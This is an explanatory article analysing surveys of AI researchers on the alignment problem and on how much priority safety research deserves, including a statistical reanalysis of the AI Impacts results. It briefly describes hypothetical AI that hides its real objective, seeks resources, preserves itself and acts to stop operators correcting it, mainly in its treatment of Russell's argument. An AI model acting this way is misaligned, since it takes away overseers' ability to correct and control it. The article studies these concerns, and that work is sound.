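# What AI Researchers Say in Surveys About the Alignment Problem and the Priority of Safety Research

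## What the surveys ask about: alignment, safety research and priority

Since 2016, several research groups have surveyed people who publish in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Most of these surveys have concentrated on forecasts, such as when machines will match human workers. A smaller set of questions covers AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, and the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people want and not merely what they literally specified. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent to researchers who had published at leading AI venues in four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The share of respondents who want society to give safety research more priority rose from just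 under half in 2016 to 72% in December 2024. Only a small part of AI research is about safety, so many researchers seem to favour work that they do not do themselves.

### The alignment problem

Suppose a news site's owners want to recommend articles worth readers' time, but nobody can measure that when a page loads, so the engineers program the site to maximize clicks instead. Article A gets 60 clicks for every 1,000 times it appears, and 48 of those readers are glad they read it. Article B, which has an alarming and misleading headline, gets 90 clicks but leaves only 18 readers glad. The program will show B. It is working as designed, and a faster computer or more data on readers' habits would only make it better at finding articles like B.

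*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) cites work criticizing recommender systems for fostering addiction or polarization by maximizing click rates. The worry about advanced AI is similar, but such systems could pursue a badly chosen target more inventively and resist people's attempts to correct them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this argument, and AI Impacts shows survey respondents a summary of it before asking what they think.

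However, researchers do not all mean the same thing by "alignment". Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want it to do. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance concerns what a system optimizes for, and reflects the fear that a future AI, smarter than people, might hide its real objective until nobody can interfere. If the owners of the news site wanted only clicks, their recommender succeeds under Task Reliability but may still fail under Social Judiciousness, while Takeover Avoidance hardly applies to it.

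These ideals can conflict. Reducing a language model's tendency to state falsehoods makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about AI takeover may still object, because the change also makes the model more competent, and that person fears competence without specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues base this argument on cases rather than measurements, and they leave it to future experiments to test how closely fewer falsehoods go together with a greater ability to deceive. Two survey respondents who both call alignment important may therefore have quite different problems in mind, unless the survey question specifies which one it means.

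### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. It differs from safety research in its aim, which is hard to determine from a paper. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of safety research that AI Impacts has used since its first survey. It covers AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimize potential risks, and it excludes any reduction in risk that greater capability would bring anyway. A better vision system for a self-driving car will prevent some collisions, but it would not count if the engineers built it simply to make the car drive better. The definition also covers non-technical work. Its examples include research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and policy research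 on how to maximize the public benefits of AI.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues rewrote this definition for their 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), after consulting safety researchers. The new version covers work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at acting as the operator intends. It does not exclude gains that come with greater capability, and it does not mention existential risk.

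The definitions differ on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. A tool that highlights the parts of an X-ray which led a diagnostic program to its answer falls under the 2019 definition, which lists making algorithms interpretable to humans as an example without further conditions. AI Impacts includes interpretability only where the purpose is safety and robustness and the focus is not on capabilities, so whether the tool counts depends on why someone built it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to sort conference papers by subject, applies a third set of rules. It places interpretability under safety if the work yields general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the model is a toy. It places explanations aimed at the people whom a decision affects under ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow systems,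 probably including the X-ray tool, under reliability.

Robustness is also hard to classify. A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from the data it learned from, or when an adversary tampers with them. Zhang and colleagues give this as another example of safety research, which makes sense because a system that fails under unfamiliar conditions can hurt people. But robustness also makes a product better, so a company would pay for it whatever it thought about the risks of AI. Silva counts defending a language model or an AI agent against adversarial inputs as safety, but counts the same defence for a narrow image classifier as reliability. This distinction is meant to keep generic gains in reliability from being counted as safety.

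When Silva used a narrower definition to reclassify 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classed as safety research, only 27.3% still qualified. Majorities in two surveys may therefore both support "more safety research" but want different research.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to sum up a survey by saying that researchers "take alignment seriously". That phrase can stand for any of five claims:

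1. The problem is real: AI systems could satisfy their stated objectives and defeat the purpose behind them.
2. The problem is important, in that the consequences would be serious.
3. The problem is hard to solve.
4. The problem is worth working on now.
5. Society should spend more on AI safety research than it does.

None of these claims entails the next. A roboticist might agree that advanced systems will exploit badly specified goals, that the damage could be great and that a solution will be difficult, but think today's systems are too unlike those future ones for present work to carry over. She can consistently believe that the problem is real, important and hard, but that work on it should wait twenty years. She might still want society to spend more on safety research, because AI Impacts' definition of the term includes formal verification, which she values for today's software. A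 colleague might find the argument about misspecified goals fanciful but also want more safety research, because he is thinking of medical software that fails on unfamiliar patients. Another researcher might consider alignment real, important, hard and urgent but see no need for more funding, because she thinks there is already more money than people able to use it well.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that survey participants tended to rate the alignment problem as important and difficult, but not as more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people in AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defines as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than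 the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since these figures add up to 119%, at least about 19% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, unless many people skipped one. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that weaker, nearer-term systems could cause.

The questionnaires separate only some of the five claims. The AI Impacts item on Russell's argument asks in separate parts whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. It has no separate part on whether the problem is real. The prioritization question asks how much society should prioritize safety research, without specifying money, so a respondent can answer "more" while thinking of talent or attention. Neither item asks whether respondents do safety research or would be willing to.

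### Who answers, and on what scale

An "AI researcher" in these surveys is usually someone who has published a paper at a leading venue. In machine learning, the leading venues are mostly annual peer-reviewed conferences, especially NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning). AI Impacts invited authors from those two in 2016 and 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal for 2023. This broader sample could make comparisons with earlier years less reliable, but where Grace and colleagues checked, NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers as the whole sample.

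Authorship is a loose criterion for choosing respondents, since it includes doctoral students with one paper as well as heads of laboratories, but misses engineers who build commercial products and never publish. Response rates also differ between groups. A third of the respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues were PhD students, compared with a fifth of a random sample of non-respondents. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15% among the people it reached. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The typical respondent is therefore somewhat more academic and more junior than the typical author. Field also invited people with no publications if they had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning. Most of the safety researchers in that sample came from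 a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Most of the questions on alignment and safety offer five ordered answers. Zhang and colleagues asked how much priority safety research should have relative to today, and respondents could choose "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more". The researchers scored these answers from −2 to 2 and also offered a "don't know" option. Survey reports usually add the top two categories together, which for a prioritization question gives the share of respondents who want more priority.

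Adding the "more" and "much more" shares gives a simple figure, but it hides how many people chose each answer. Suppose that 10 of 100 respondents answer "less", 20 "about the same", 60 "more" and 10 "much more". If 30 people later move from "more" to "much more", the combined share stays at 70%, but the "much more" group grows from 10% to 40% and the average score, on a scale from −2 to 2, rises from 0.7 to 1.0. If 5 people then move from "about the same" to "more" and 25 others drop from "much more" to "more", the combined share rises to 75% while the average falls to 0.8. Averaging also means counting every step on the scale as the same size, so it helps to see all five percentages.

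The baseline for a prioritization question also changes over time, because respondents compare how much they want society to prioritize safety research with how much they believe it does at present. If the field grew between 2016 and 2024, an unchanged share wanting more means that researchers wanted a higher level of effort in 2024 than in 2016. Respondents may also misjudge the current level, which the question does not state.

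### The studies

Some of the evidence comes from interviews and a count of papers rather than questionnaires. Field took the wording of the statements from interviews Vael Gates held in 2022 with around 100 AI researchers, who were asked to respond to standard arguments for existential risk from AI. Silva's count of papers helps show how much safety research there is.

| Study | Fieldwork | Population | Sample size | Matter relevant to alignment and safety |
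|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | about 350 | Russell's argument; priority of safety research |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | Familiarity with safety research; its priority |
| AI Impacts 2022 | 2022 | Random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 700 | Russell's argument; priority of safety research |
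| Gates | 2022 | AI researchers, in interviews | about 100 | Responses to arguments about AI risk |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 | Russell's argument; priority of safety research |
| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | — | Priority of safety research |
| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly academics, with some industry staff and safety researchers | 111 | Familiarity with safety concepts; agreement with nine statements |
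| Silva | Papers from 2020–2025 | Main-track papers at ten conferences | 69,290 papers | Share of papers on safety and on ethics |

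## The question on Stuart Russell's alignment argument, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts asked about Stuart Russell's argument in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the last two, most respondents called the problem he describes at least very important, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those problems.

### The argument that respondents read

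Russell published his argument in 2014 in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, his contribution to a discussion on the website Edge. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* give the same wording, and the 2023 survey used the argument again.

Russell is concerned about AI's ability to make high-quality decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". Quality here means how well the expected outcomes score on the system's objective, or utility function. He gives two reasons for concern. The first is that the objective may not match the values of the human race, which are very difficult to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

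Russell then argues that when a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell likens this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

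Respondents then rated how important the problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on it today and how hard it was. Each part had five possible answers.

The first version of the 2023 paper by Grace and colleagues reported the results as views on "the alignment problem", while the journal version uses the phrase "a key concern with highly advanced AI". The later label is closer to what respondents saw. The passage they read contains the word "aligned" once and does not mention misinformation, unreliable chatbots or most other topics that researchers now discuss as part of alignment. It is closest to Takeover Avoidance among the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish.

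### Why a missing variable can end up at an extreme

Suppose a water authority divides 100 units of river water a day between farms and a downstream wetland. Residents care equally about both, and each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before, so let the benefit from each share be its square root. The engineers who write the objective for the authority's computer program include the farms but forget the wetland.

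| Water to farms | Water to wetland | Program's score | Benefit to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The authority starts on the first row. A weak program, which can find only modest improvements, shifts water to the farms until the split is even, and the residents are better off. A more capable program shifts more. Its score keeps rising, but every unit past the halfway point harms the residents, and the best possible program leaves the wetland dry. Greater capability makes things worse here because the program gets better at raising a score that no longer reflects what people want. The weak program's good results would also have been a poor guide to the strong one's behavior.

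The wetland ends up with no water because, under this objective, any water left there counts as wasted. If the wetland had its own spring, forgetting it would have done no harm, which is presumably why Russell says "often" rather than "always". The engineers could add a rule that the wetland must get at least 30 units. The program would then settle on 70 and 30, and the residents would do nearly as well as they could. But that rule fixes only the omission somebody noticed. If the engineers also forgot the groundwater, a capable program may start pumping it, so much of the argument depends on Russell's first reason, that people's values are difficult to pin down.

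His second reason matters because people would normally notice a dry wetland and rewrite the program. A system that can model its operators could predict that a rewrite would send less water to the farms, and could act to prevent it. This claim is much stronger than his claim about missing variables, and researchers seem to treat the two differently. In 2023 Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked respondents how likely it was that some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would show each one. Most respondents (82.3%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. A researcher who accepts Russell's point about optimization but doubts his point about self-preservation has to combine both views in one answer to the Russell question.

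### How the answers changed

AI Impacts published all the percentages for 2022:

| Importance | 2022 | Value of work today | 2022 | Difficulty | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable | 33% | As hard | 29% |
| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
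| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

The written results for 2016 and 2023 include figures for only some of the answers, and charts show the rest. A dash in the next table marks an answer with no written figure.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | — |
| Very important | — | 37% | 41% |
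| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| At least as valuable to work on as other AI problems | about a third | 60% | — |
| Much more valuable | 1% | 8% | — |
| Harder | — | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 9% | 26% | 21% |

In its account of the 2016 survey, AI Impacts wrote of "broad support" among machine learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That was a fair description of their views on the importance of Russell's problem, but a generous one of their views on the value of working on it, which about two thirds thought less valuable than other work in AI.

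By 2022, the share of researchers who thought work on the problem was at least as valuable as other work had risen from about a third to 60%, and a larger share chose the top category on all three scales. Grace and colleagues write that researchers rated the problem as more important, more urgent and more difficult to solve than in 2016.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is less clear. The combined share choosing the two highest categories of importance fell from 58% to 54%, while the share choosing the two highest categories of difficulty stayed at 57%. In both cases, answers shifted from the top category to the one below it. The share choosing "among the most important problems in the field" fell by eight percentage points, and the share choosing "much harder" fell by five.

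Whether the fall is more than chance depends partly on how many people answered. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, and the written results do not give a separate count for the Russell question. The prioritization question drew 263 answers in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If the Russell question drew about as many, the eight-point fall in the top category is about three times the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to sampling alone), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The four-point fall in the combined share is only 1.2 times the standard error and could easily be chance.

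A change in who answered might still explain some of the fall. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If people with little interest in AI risk were more likely to quit partway in 2022, those who remained would have looked more concerned than researchers in general. Other results from the two surveys are mixed. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%. But when Grace and colleagues asked directly for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. It seems safest to say that most respondents in both years considered Russell's problem important and difficult, but fewer gave it the highest ratings in 2023.

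AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but it is unclear whether that round repeated the Russell question. The 2024 result on the priority of safety research does not show what respondents thought of Russell's argument, which is a separate claim.

### Important and hard, but not more valuable today

It may seem odd to call a problem very important and harder than most but work on it no more valuable than other work, though fewer people may have given this combination of answers than the summary suggests. In 2022, 58% placed the problem in the top two categories of importance, and 40% thought work on it less valuable or much less valuable than other work. These add up to 98%, so possibly nobody gave both answers.

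Since 82% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, at least 22% must have done so while considering it less worth working on today than other AI problems. And since only 27% thought the work more valuable than other work, at least 31% must have called the problem at least very important without considering work on it more valuable. Both minimums assume that nearly everyone answered all three parts.

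The difference between the two scales explains much of this second group. The importance scale is absolute, so a respondent could call every problem in AI "very important", whereas the value scale is relative. If respondents consistently rated ten problems against one another, the average would have to be near "as valuable as other problems". Scoring the 2022 answers from −2 to 2 gives an average of −0.15 for value, just below parity, and 0.64 for difficulty. So respondents on average thought the problem clearly harder than other problems, but nearly as worthwhile to work on. That is quite a high rating for value, given that most respondents had chosen to work on something else and presumably thought it mattered.

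It still leaves the 22% or more who thought the problem at least moderately important but the work less valuable. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the 2023 results, calls it "crazy" that so few people placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field. One reason the 22% might have had comes up in the discussion of that commentary. The mathematician Richard Hamming proposed that a problem with large consequences is important only if a researcher also has "a reasonable attack" on it. By this standard, time travel is not an important problem in physics, though achieving it would change the world.

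Respondents evidently did not use "important" in Hamming's sense, or fewer would have applied it to a problem they considered so hard. But his criterion could easily have affected their answers about value. A researcher who has no idea what experiment to run on one problem may think her next year is better spent on another where she does, even if she worries a lot about the first.

From 2016 to 2022, the ratings for difficulty and value rose together. If difficulty were holding down the value of the work in this way, we would expect the value rating to fall as the difficulty rating rose. The joint rise does not refute Hamming's criterion, because a problem can look harder and more approachable at the same time. Someone who tries to get a language model to follow instructions reliably may discover a dozen unforeseen obstacles, each of which gives her something to study. But it does suggest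 that "hard" is a poor proxy for "no line of attack". AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they could see a line of attack, but it has published anonymized answers, so anyone could check whether the people who called the problem "much harder" also thought the work less valuable.

Another possible reason is that the systems Russell describes may be many decades away, which could make work on them now premature. The surveys allow a rough test of this, because respondents also forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

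The large rise in ratings of value came between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast date hardly moved. When the date moved thirteen years earlier in 2023, Grace and colleagues found the same pattern as before, with respondents not generally rating the work as more valuable. If forecasts drove the ratings, the large rise should have come in 2023 instead. This test is crude, because an unchanged date was six years closer in 2022 than in 2016, and "same pattern" could include a small rise in 2023. The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable gave a combined date of 2116, and a researcher with that date in mind has more reason to wait.

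Even so, waiting is hard to reconcile with the belief that the problem is unusually difficult. Suppose a researcher expects such machines in 2047 and thinks the problem will take thirty years to solve at the present rate of work. By 2023 she was already six years late. She can defend waiting only if she expects later work to go much faster, perhaps because researchers will then have more advanced systems to experiment on. That expectation about how research progresses is reasonable, but distant forecasts alone do not establish it.

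The difference between the scales seems to account for more than either of the other two explanations. Hamming's criterion and prematurity probably explain why some of the 40% thought the work less valuable, though the published figures do not show how many.

### What a low rating can mean

Someone can give a low rating without thinking Russell is wrong about the danger. Some critics argue that nobody can solve the alignment problem, and one version of their argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the mathematics of computation. The theorem covers properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never produces an output that its operators would reject" seems to be such a property, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every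 AI system whether it is aligned. The critics conclude that research aimed at guaranteed alignment has an impossible goal.

Rice's theorem is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The theorem rules out a test that works for *every* program, but engineers can still design a particular program so that they can prove things about it, as people who do formal verification already do. The theorem also shows that no universal procedure could recognize all aligned systems, but this does not mean that no such system can exist. The argument might still worry someone who thinks companies will keep building systems too large and irregular for anybody to prove much about them.

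A respondent who accepts the impossibility argument might well choose "among the most important problems in the field", "much harder" and "much less valuable", because she thinks the danger is grave and research will not remove it. She may want companies to slow down instead. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one. The published results do not show how these respondents rated Russell's problem.

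Another respondent might accept the same impossibility argument but choose "not a real problem", because they think a question with no possible answer is not a research problem. A third might reject the goal. Russell's passage treats the values of the human race as a single set, and someone who thinks the pressing issue is *whose* values an AI system serves could consider the problem badly posed.

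Many low ratings may reflect a real lack of concern about the problem. A researcher may think that ordinary testing will catch badly specified objectives, as it catches other faults, or that Russell's second reason is false because nothing in the training of an AI system would give it an interest in its own survival. Only 4% of respondents in 2022 said the problem was not real, but a further 14% called it unimportant. Because the questionnaire offered only fixed answers, we can't tell which researchers in this group were complacent and which were despairing.

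### Agreeing after reading one side

High ratings are also hard to interpret, because a respondent can agree that an argument "points at an important problem" without believing that the danger is real. A structural engineer could agree that an argument about bridges swaying in the wind points at an important problem and still be confident that next year's bridges will stand, because engineers know about wind and test for it. Her answer would reflect what she thinks goes wrong if people neglect the problem, but it would be little evidence of whether she expects them to neglect it.

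The design of AI Impacts' question may also have encouraged agreement. Respondents read an eminent computer scientist's case for concern, illustrated with the story of King Midas, but no case against it. They could have read, for example, that engineers now train language models on large bodies of text and on people's ratings of the output, so a model may pick up wishes that nobody thought to write down. Russell's defenders would answer that these ratings are another imperfect measure of what people want. Of the five answers on importance, two begin with "no" and three with "yes", so a respondent who picks the middle one to avoid taking sides has answered yes. The shares for "at least moderately important" therefore probably overstate agreement, and the 54% who chose one of the top two answers in 2023 is a safer figure to quote.

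The same researchers also seem sceptical of much of the worry about AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of those who answered, 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", about the same share as called Russell's problem at least very important.

Russell's prose may have won over people who would otherwise have dismissed the subject. The two results are also compatible if respondents had different worries in mind. In 2016, AI Impacts received 74 written answers about the most important misunderstandings of AI. The most common answer, given by 13 respondents, was that people underestimate how far away artificial general intelligence is. Five said that people imagine AI going outside its programming. Russell would agree with those five, since his argument is about a program that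 pursues its objective exactly as written.

The best evidence that respondents did not simply endorse whatever they read comes from another question in the same surveys. AI Impacts gave them an equally one-sided argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In 2022, only 33% of respondents rated it likely or quite likely, while 46% rated it unlikely or quite unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because "broadly correct" is a stricter standard than "points at an important problem", and Russell's argument might also have scored lower if respondents had been asked whether it was correct.

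In a separate question with no argument attached, respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, and 51% of those who answered in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10%. Having just read about King Midas might have raised some people's estimates, and people are poor at estimating small probabilities. But these answers make it hard to argue that researchers see Russell's problem as important only in the abstract. People who had thought more about the issue also gave higher probabilities of extinction, with a median of 9% compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. This counts against the idea that concern fades once people have heard both sides, although worried people may spend more time thinking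 about AI risk.

In interviews that Vael Gates held in 2022, researchers could respond to the alignment argument, and they were fairly evenly split on whether it was valid. A larger survey could test the effect of hearing both sides by giving half the sample Russell's passage alone and the other half the passage with a good rebuttal. AI Impacts has already varied the wording of other questions at random. In 2023, half of those who answered the question about safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models, and it made no significant difference to their answers. If about 54% of both groups still called the alignment problem at least very important, the objection that respondents read only Russell's side would be much weaker. If the figure fell to 30% among those who read the rebuttal, much of the apparent agreement would have come from reading only his side.

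## AI Impacts' question on prioritizing safety research, 2016 to 2024

Besides the Russell question, AI Impacts asks respondents how much priority AI safety research should have, without presenting an argument. About half of respondents wanted it to have more priority in 2016, and about seven in ten did in each of the next three surveys. The rise after 2016 is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the small increases since 2022.

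### What respondents read

Respondents first see AI Impacts' definition of safety research, which Grace and colleagues quote as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond what "increasing AI system capabilities" already achieves. AI Impacts then asks what priority society ought to give this research compared with the priority it has now. The five possible answers run from "much less" to "much more".

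The four examples are interpretability work done for safety, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI. The last fits the definition badly, since increasing a benefit differs from reducing a risk. An economist who studies how poor countries could gain from machine translation seems to be doing safety research according to the example but not according to the definition. Respondents who go by the examples may therefore have a wider field in mind, which makes it easier to want more research in it.

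The definition and the four examples were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the earlier surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has used almost entirely identical questions every year, so respondents in 2024 presumably read the same definition.

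The one known change is the extra example about bias, which half of the 2023 respondents saw. It described methods for finding, measuring and reducing bias in AI models so that their decisions are fair, work that many researchers would call ethics. If respondents weighed each example, an extra one that many of them care about should have raised the scores. But Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.56).

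This test rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.14 standard deviations, which could move the share who want safety research prioritized more by roughly five percentage points. That is more than the share changed between 2022 and 2024.

### The 2016 figure

Accounts of the 2016 survey put the share of respondents who wanted safety research prioritized more at 47%, 48% or 49%. Zhang and colleagues give 47%, citing the original paper, while Grace and colleagues give 49%. With 167 answers, the difference between those two figures represents two to four people.

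Rounding explains at most part of this discrepancy. Rounding the shares for "more" and "much more" to whole percentages before adding them can change the total by up to one point. That could turn 48% into 47% or 49%, but not 47% into 49%, so at least one of these figures must come from a slightly different set of answers.

The results for another question in the same survey suggest a recount. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports that 65% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their career. Grace and colleagues later gave 67% for the same 2016 question. Perhaps they went back to the raw answers and treated unfinished questionnaires differently. The difference matters little because the uncertainty from having so few answers is several times larger.

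### Chance and the size of the changes

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that 72% of respondents in the 2024 survey wanted more or much more safety research. AI Impacts' page on the 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents in each survey. Grace and colleagues chart the split among the five answers but don't print the percentages, so the table below gives the combined share for "more" and "much more".

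| Survey | All respondents | Answered this question | Share wanting more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% | 41–57% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% | 62–74% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% | 68–72% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | about 750 (assumed) | 72% | 69–75% |

Just under half of all respondents answered this question in 2016 and 2023, and the last row assumes the same for 2024.

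The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 2016, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/167), or 3.9 percentage points, so the interval extends 7.6 points either side of 49%. The 2023 survey had eight times as many answers, so its interval is about a third as wide.

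To compare two surveys, we need an interval for the change between them:

| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | +19 | +10 to +28 |
| 2022 to 2023 | +2 | −4 to +8 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +2 | −2 to +6 |
| 2022 to 2024 | +4 | −2 to +10 |

The rise from 2016 to 2022 is about four times its standard error, so the people who answered in those two years must have really differed. The intervals for the later changes all include zero. The conclusion would be the same even if all 1,580 respondents had answered the question in 2024, because the four-point change since 2022 would still be only 1.3 times its standard error.

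The share rose twice in a row, but samples of these sizes would produce two successive increases about one time in five even if opinion had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 72%, AI Impacts would need about 8,000 answers in each survey, six times as many as it got in 2023.

The median answer rose from "about the same" in 2016, when just over half of respondents did not want safety research prioritized more, to at least "more" since 2022. The 2016 split was so close that two or three more people choosing "more" would have changed the median. Zhang and colleagues found that 68% wanted more priority in 2019, which suggests that most of the rise between 2016 and 2022 had happened by then.

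These surveys do not follow the same people over time, so the increase could have come from researchers changing their minds or from newcomers to a fast-growing field who already held different views.

### Changes in who answered

AI Impacts widened its invitations only in 2023, when it added the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The added venues therefore cannot explain the large rise before then.

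Grace and colleagues' published comparison of the old and new venues covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, but not the priority of safety research. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 68% of them wanted more safety research, as in 2022, and 73% of the others did, the total would be 70%. So a five-point difference between the groups could account for the whole increase from 2022 to 2023. Comparing the two groups in the published answers would show whether it does.

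The 2024 survey used the same six venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. The response rate had been 15% a year earlier. The drop may not bias the answers, but it is another reason not to interpret a two-point change.

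According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. This could bias the result in either direction. Staff at these companies might be more worried than other researchers because they see the most capable systems first, or less worried because they have chosen to build them.

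The absence of staff who build the most advanced systems probably makes little difference to the overall percentage. Suppose they are 5% of all AI researchers, none of them answered, and their support for more safety research is 40 points lower than everyone else's. Including them would lower the overall figure from 72% to 70%. But a small group can do much of the work that matters, and the survey provides little evidence about whether these staff want more safety research.

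Respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's article appeared amid warnings from current and former staff of the leading laboratories, but those warnings came too late to influence the answers.

### The objection that the survey is about existential risk

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has objected that the survey is framed around existential risk. If he is right, people who find that framing misguided may decline to answer, which would leave a sample too favourable to safety research. The framing could also affect those who answer, since someone who has just estimated the chance of human extinction may be more likely to say that society should do more about safety.

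Grace addresses criticism of this kind in the AI Impacts FAQ. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, offered $50 and sent several reminders. These steps should have drawn in people with no special interest in the subject. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit in disapproval.

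This is a good answer to the concern about who responds, at least on whether a majority wants more safety research. If the population were evenly divided, supporters of more safety research would have had to respond at a rate of 21% and everyone else at 9% to produce the 2023 result, making the second group 43% as likely to respond as the first. The largest difference Grace and colleagues measured between respondents and non-respondents was much smaller, with people in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

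Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure. If the figure were right, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted in 2023. If none of them wanted more safety research, and the other 91.5% held the same views as the respondents, 64% of everyone contacted would want more, compared with 70% of respondents.

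Safety researchers may be more likely than others to take part, which would bias the result upward too. Grace sets a rough upper limit on their number at 10.3% of respondents, the proportion who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of these people wanted more safety research, leaving them out would reduce the 2023 share to 67%. Making both corrections, which rest on deliberately harsh assumptions, still leaves a clear majority of 61%.

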